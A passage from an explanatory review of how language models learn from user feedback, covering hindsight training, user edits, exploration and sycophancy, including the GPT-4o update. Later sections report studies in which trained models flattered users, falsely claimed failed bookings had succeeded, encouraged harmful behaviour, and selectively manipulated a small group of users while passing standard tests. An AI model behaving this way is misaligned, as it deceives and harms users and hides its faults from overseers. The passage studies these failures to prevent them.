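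In a small study, ten people compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with personalised rewards 74.0% of the time. Training on rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, however, and only pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

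Users' follow-ups explain only part of the improvement. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the model trained on rewrites guided by the follow-ups won 52.0%. A model trained on new answers, generated without the follow-up or the original answer, won 46.3%, so the follow-ups added about 6 of the 19.5 percentage points.

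Filtering the rewrites also increased the gain in the user-based evaluation from 2.5 points to 23.4. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answers, and removed low-quality examples. Real follow-ups can be harmful or contradict the user's earlier requests, so a rewrite that follows them isn't always an improvement.

### Using the next message as hindsight

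A model can learn from a follow-up without writing a new answer. The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, asks how the model would have judged its own answer if it had known what the user was about to say. For each token y_i of the original answer to prompt x, it calculates

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)],

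where o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable.

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model still assigns a high probability to "YES" as the start of the answer, but a much lower probability to the rest of the sentence. If the probability of a token falls from 50% to 5%, its A_i is −2.3. The signal is close to zero when the user just changes the subject. The method needs no reward model.

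The researchers started with about 20,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up, which this method requires. The other 14,000 provided about 50,000 exchanges. The researchers also tried 14,000 random conversations. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
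|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the data needed no labeling, and older models had written all the answers in it. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its score on general requests from 37.9 to 18.9. The hindsight method instead raised that score to 46.1, but lowered the score for hard mathematics and coding from 9.0 to 7.8.

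The method adapts to individual users much faster, at least in simulation. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. This speed could also let a user steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method doesn't distinguish benign from malicious feedback.

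### Which reactions should change the model?

A single follow-up message can mix several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, ask for an analogy about kitchens and then request an unrelated poem. If the model learned from the whole message at once, it might start putting kitchen analogies in its answers to everyone.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request. A part that every fully correct answer must satisfy, such as the factual correction, is a "Fix". A part that only selects among correct answers, such as the analogy, is a "Spec". A part that gives no reliable guidance about the original request, such as the poem, is "Null".

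The Generalist, a small add-on to the model, learns the Fixes and changes the default answer. The Specialist, another small add-on, takes the request and the default answer as input and either keeps the answer or recommends a refinement. Neither learns from the Nulls. The reported results are strong on two benchmarks of learning from feedback.

Separating tastes from corrections is important because satisfied users rarely comment. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 users are happy without an analogy and say nothing, while 100 ask for one. Every comment about analogies is then a request for one, even though most users were happy without one.

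Polite users cause a different problem. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language-model agents that did 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. It covered 127 simulated deployments, some lasting a year. In some deployments, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result.

One version of this judge misclassified polite remarks as approval when users had given up. Three of the five shopping agents that relied on it collapsed after learning from these failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of the five agents close to the level of agents that learned from the true outcomes, but only for about two weeks. Their performance then declined because the judge accepted too few lessons, although those it accepted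 were reliable.

Across 97 shopping deployments, the share of failures among an agent's lessons was a strong predictor of its final performance, with a rank correlation of −0.81. (A value of −1 would mean that more failures always went with a worse result.)

Reading reactions better can't solve the problem when users don't know the outcome because, as Kongsilp points out, a reaction can't contain information that the user didn't have. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't check whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

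### When users write the better answer

Some users correct an answer themselves. A customer-service worker, for example, may edit a model's draft before sending it. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat the edited text as a response that the user prefers to the draft. The edit doesn't have to be perfect. In the simplest version of their theory, it only has to close at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible response:

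R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α · [R(best) − R(draft)].

If the draft has a reward of 4, the best response 10 and the edit 5.5, α is 0.25.

When users edit a system's drafts, they supply the alternatives that the learner would otherwise have to explore. The learner can therefore always show the draft it considers best without getting stuck on an inferior response, as other greedy learners can. If the draft is far from the best response, the edit must improve it noticeably. Because the learner had ranked the draft at least as high as the edited text, the edit exposes a mistake that the learner can correct.

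When rewards are a linear function of known features, total regret grows at most in proportion to √T/α, however many responses are possible. A learner that has to find alternatives itself may need far more exploration. In the earlier example, the reference model wrote the better response only once in 518 samples, whereas one edit could supply it immediately.

The researchers tested the idea with a language model that played the user and wrote improved responses. On a summarisation task, the model trained on these improvements beat the starting model in 67% of comparisons, against 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own drafts. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. In a smaller experiment, the model kept learning even when about 40% of the "improvements" were worse than the drafts.

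Real users may be less helpful than this simulated expert, which had already learned the task from preference data. People tend to change a few words and leave the structure alone. If they get a draft in style A, they may tidy it up without considering style B. α is then small, and at 0.05 the bound on regret is 20 times as high as at 1. A user who sends the draft unchanged provides no alternative.

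### Answers that nobody gave

Records of conversations contain even less information about alternatives. A user who complains points out a fault in one answer, but the better answer used in training is usually the model's own guess, which the user never sees. A reward model can check the guess, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of answers.

Suppose a company's records contain only answers in style A, and many users complain that the answers are too long. Training on the complaints may produce shorter answers in style A and raise the acceptance rate, but the company can't learn from these records whether users would prefer style B.

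Reweighting the records doesn't help with answers that the old model never gave, a limit the translation systems also had. It also requires the probability that the old model assigned to each answer. WildChat doesn't include these probabilities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

Feedback is also missing from users who leave without comment. The 6,000 conversations without a follow-up may include users who got what they wanted and others who gave up. Personalised rewards let a model train on these requests, but they rely on the user's earlier conversations and don't show what the user thought of this answer.

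*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* expects major gains from replacing its fixed data with a model's own live conversations, from which the model would keep learning. A developer could then test a rewritten answer by giving it to the next person with a similar request, who would bear the risk that it is worse than the original.

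## Does exploring more help when the feedback misleads?

A system that learns from people can try too few kinds of answer and never collect evidence on the best one. It can also measure the wrong thing, such as whether users liked an answer rather than whether it helped them, or measure too early, before users know how the answer turned out. Exploring more fixes only the first problem. With either of the others, exploring more efficiently leads the system to the wrong answer sooner.

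### A candid style and a flattering one

Suppose an assistant can give advice in a candid style or a flattering one. It sees whether users approve of an answer, but not whether the answer helped. The figures are invented:

| Style | Answers that help | Answers that users approve |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 65% |
| Flattering | 60% | 80% |

Every sound exploration rule settles on flattery here. With these approval rates, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 151 trials of the candid style among the first 10,000 users. A learner that explores this little loses only about 23 approvals, so it is close to perfect as measured by approval. But the other 9,849 users get flattery, and about 985 fewer answers help than if all users had received candid advice.

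Cruder rules lose fewer helpful answers. Random trials on 10% of users would give about 500 people the candid style and lose about 950 helpful answers, while tossing a coin for every user would lose only 500. A greedy learner that tries each style once has at least a 13% chance of getting stuck on the candid style, which is the better outcome here. Extra data makes that outcome less likely, because the candid style leads in approval about 10% of the time after 20 trials of each style but less than 1% of the time after 100.

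The table doesn't show whether approval is the wrong measure or was just collected too early. If the same users would approve of 70% of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones a month later, the assistant only has to wait and use the later ratings. But people whose plans failed might blame bad luck and still think well of the flattering advice, in which case waiting wouldn't help.

### The GPT-4o update

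Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too ready to agree with users or flatter them).

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's offline evaluations, run without live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no dedicated test for it before release. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval,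 and it launched the update.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

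The A/B test was a form of exploration, and it worked as designed. OpenAI tried an uncertain option on a few users and adopted it because they reacted well. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so the test relied partly on the same signal as the training. If that signal favoured agreeable answers, a bigger test would probably have favoured them too, with more statistical confidence.

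OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, which suggests that it measured too early as well as measuring the wrong thing.

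### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimising the KL-penalised objective used in preference training increases agreement with users' false beliefs exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference model's responses. Here r is the reward and β is the weight on the KL penalty.

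If the reward in our example is the approval rate and the reference model uses each style half the time, the best policy under the penalty flatters 54% of the time when β is 1, 82% when β is 0.1, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.02. The theorem also implies that if corrections earned more reward than agreement, the same training would make the model more candid.

A small β can lead a policy to agree with mistaken users even when corrections earn more on average. Suppose the reference model corrects a mistaken user half the time, for a reward of 0.6, and agrees the other half, for a reward of 0.4, except that one agreeing answer in 100 is charming enough to earn 1. With β at 1, the best policy agrees only 45% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 97% of the time, almost always with a charming answer. An optimistic learner would look for these answers, while one that explored little might never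 find them.

It is less clear how strongly real people favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human choices. They used a language model to grade how much each response validated the user's claims and whether the claims deserved validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more validating response than the less validating one.

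| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and it is often strongest when the user is right and agreement is appropriate. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who come closest to live users, heavily rewarded misplaced moral validation, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly penalised it. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the difference isn't only due to who was judging. Sycophancy may also have sources other than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found it in models with no such training, but adds that the finding did not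 replicate on OpenAI's base models.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tuned versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people compared these versions with the original model without knowing which was which. They rated the fine-tuned versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale.

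On 10-point scales, the fine-tuned models were also 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend instead of a tool). People rewarded both traits. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more points of approval. If that link is causal, sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 points of the improvement. By the same arithmetic, more specific answers account for about 2.2 points, so the training also improved the answers in a more useful way.

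### Asking before the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a rating can miss when it is given too early. They trained one chatbot on ratings that a language model gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings that the model gave after seeing some of the consequences. In an online experiment, 200 people then shopped with help from a chatbot. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The shoppers rated the service when they decided whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

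| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that relied on the first rating would have found the chatbots nearly tied, with the worse one slightly ahead. This was because, in the conversations, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings sometimes claimed that products had features they lacked.

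Hindsight helps only if people find out what went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

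Approval was well below average where users seemed to have already acted or made judgements against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. But it was above average where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can report a mistake later if they regret sending a message that Claude wrote, but not if they still believe a false claim. The study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a different answer, so part of the pattern may reflect the topics or the people. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

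### When the system changes its users

Exploration rules can cope with tastes that drift for outside reasons, though with some loss of performance. They have more trouble when people's tastes change because of what the system has shown them. Suppose that after months of flattery, users approve of only 50% of candid answers instead of 65%. Further trials of candid answers then strengthen the case for flattery, because they accurately measure preferences that the system helped create.

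In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested such changes in a randomised trial. They added a fixed pattern (a steering vector) to one model's internal activations to make versions with stronger or weaker relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

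In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Yet over the month the relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. Their users reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they talked to made no significant difference to their wish for companionship a month later.

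A learner that chooses a style separately for each reply would mostly measure first impressions. To detect that the friendly style's lead was shrinking, it would need month-long trials in which each person gets only one style. Even then it would choose the friendly style, which was still 4 points ahead. Asking people whether they want more of the product wouldn't solve the problem either, because using the product had made them want it more.

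Beliefs can shift much faster. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Even brief conversations with sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted these models more, which makes people's later approval a poorer guide to quality.

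### Models that learn to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might do to get a thumbs-up. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all the situations tested.

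In one case, a tool for booking travel failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Honest reports of the error got bad feedback, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to give it. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the method explored only passively, through random sampling.

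When only 2% of the users in the second situation rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. A contextual bandit should do this, since it looks for the answer that each kind of user will approve. The behaviour is also hard to detect in averages. If manipulation raised approval from 30% to 90% among 2% of users, overall approval would rise by only 1.2 points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored no worse than the original.

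Williams and colleagues expect that better exploration would make manipulation more effective. They didn't test this directly, but it is plausible because random sampling easily found the harmful strategies. The main weakness of their study is that they wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show the effect of training on such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. Simulated users can be poor substitutes for individuals. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations with the four models. It picked that person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

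### Correcting the signal

The best evidence is for slower measures, which collect feedback after people have seen the outcome. Liang and colleagues showed that hindsight improved real people's results as well as their ratings. But the shoppers in their study learned a clear-cut outcome within minutes, and advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove right or wrong. Their method avoids the wait by having a language model simulate the consequences, so it works only as well as the simulation. Waiting for the real outcome does a learner little harm, as long as enough users eventually report back.

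A company can also collect feedback from someone other than the user. The Community Alignment figures suggest that the right annotators, asked in the right way, reward misplaced agreement less. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones, so it was safer than relying on users' raw thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above the reference model's level, but applying it requires the developer to know when the user is wrong.

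Developers could let expert testers veto a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. Testers had been uneasy about that update, and their unease was justified, but this is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates.

Williams and colleagues had less success with an automated veto during training, in which another model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little except raise scores on safety tests. A veto by people at release should be harder to get around, since the model isn't trained against their verdicts.

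OpenAI also planned to let users opt in to testing some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. This would ease the problem of consent, and volunteers could explain their complaints in words instead of only giving a thumbs-down. But volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone, and OpenAI's account gives no results from such a phase.

There is still a case for trying more options on live users. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use exposes a faulty reward, and the GPT-4o episode gives this some support. OpenAI's small A/B test missed the problem, but the company recognised it within three days of starting the rollout. By then the update had reached ChatGPT's users generally, and OpenAI was watching internal signals as well as user feedback. As with Composer's unnecessary questions, people noticed the problem because they were looking at something besides the reward.

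Exploration becomes valuable again with a second measure of that kind. Suppose the assistant in our example could find out whether each answer had helped. Even with 151 candid answers among 10,000, the flattering style would look more helpful by luck less than 1% of the time. If one user in ten reported back, there would be only about 15 reports on candid answers, and the comparison would be wrong about 20% of the time. An efficient learner never drops the candid style, but tries it less and less often as the approval data count against it. An operator who doubts those data therefore has to try the candid style more often than the learner would.
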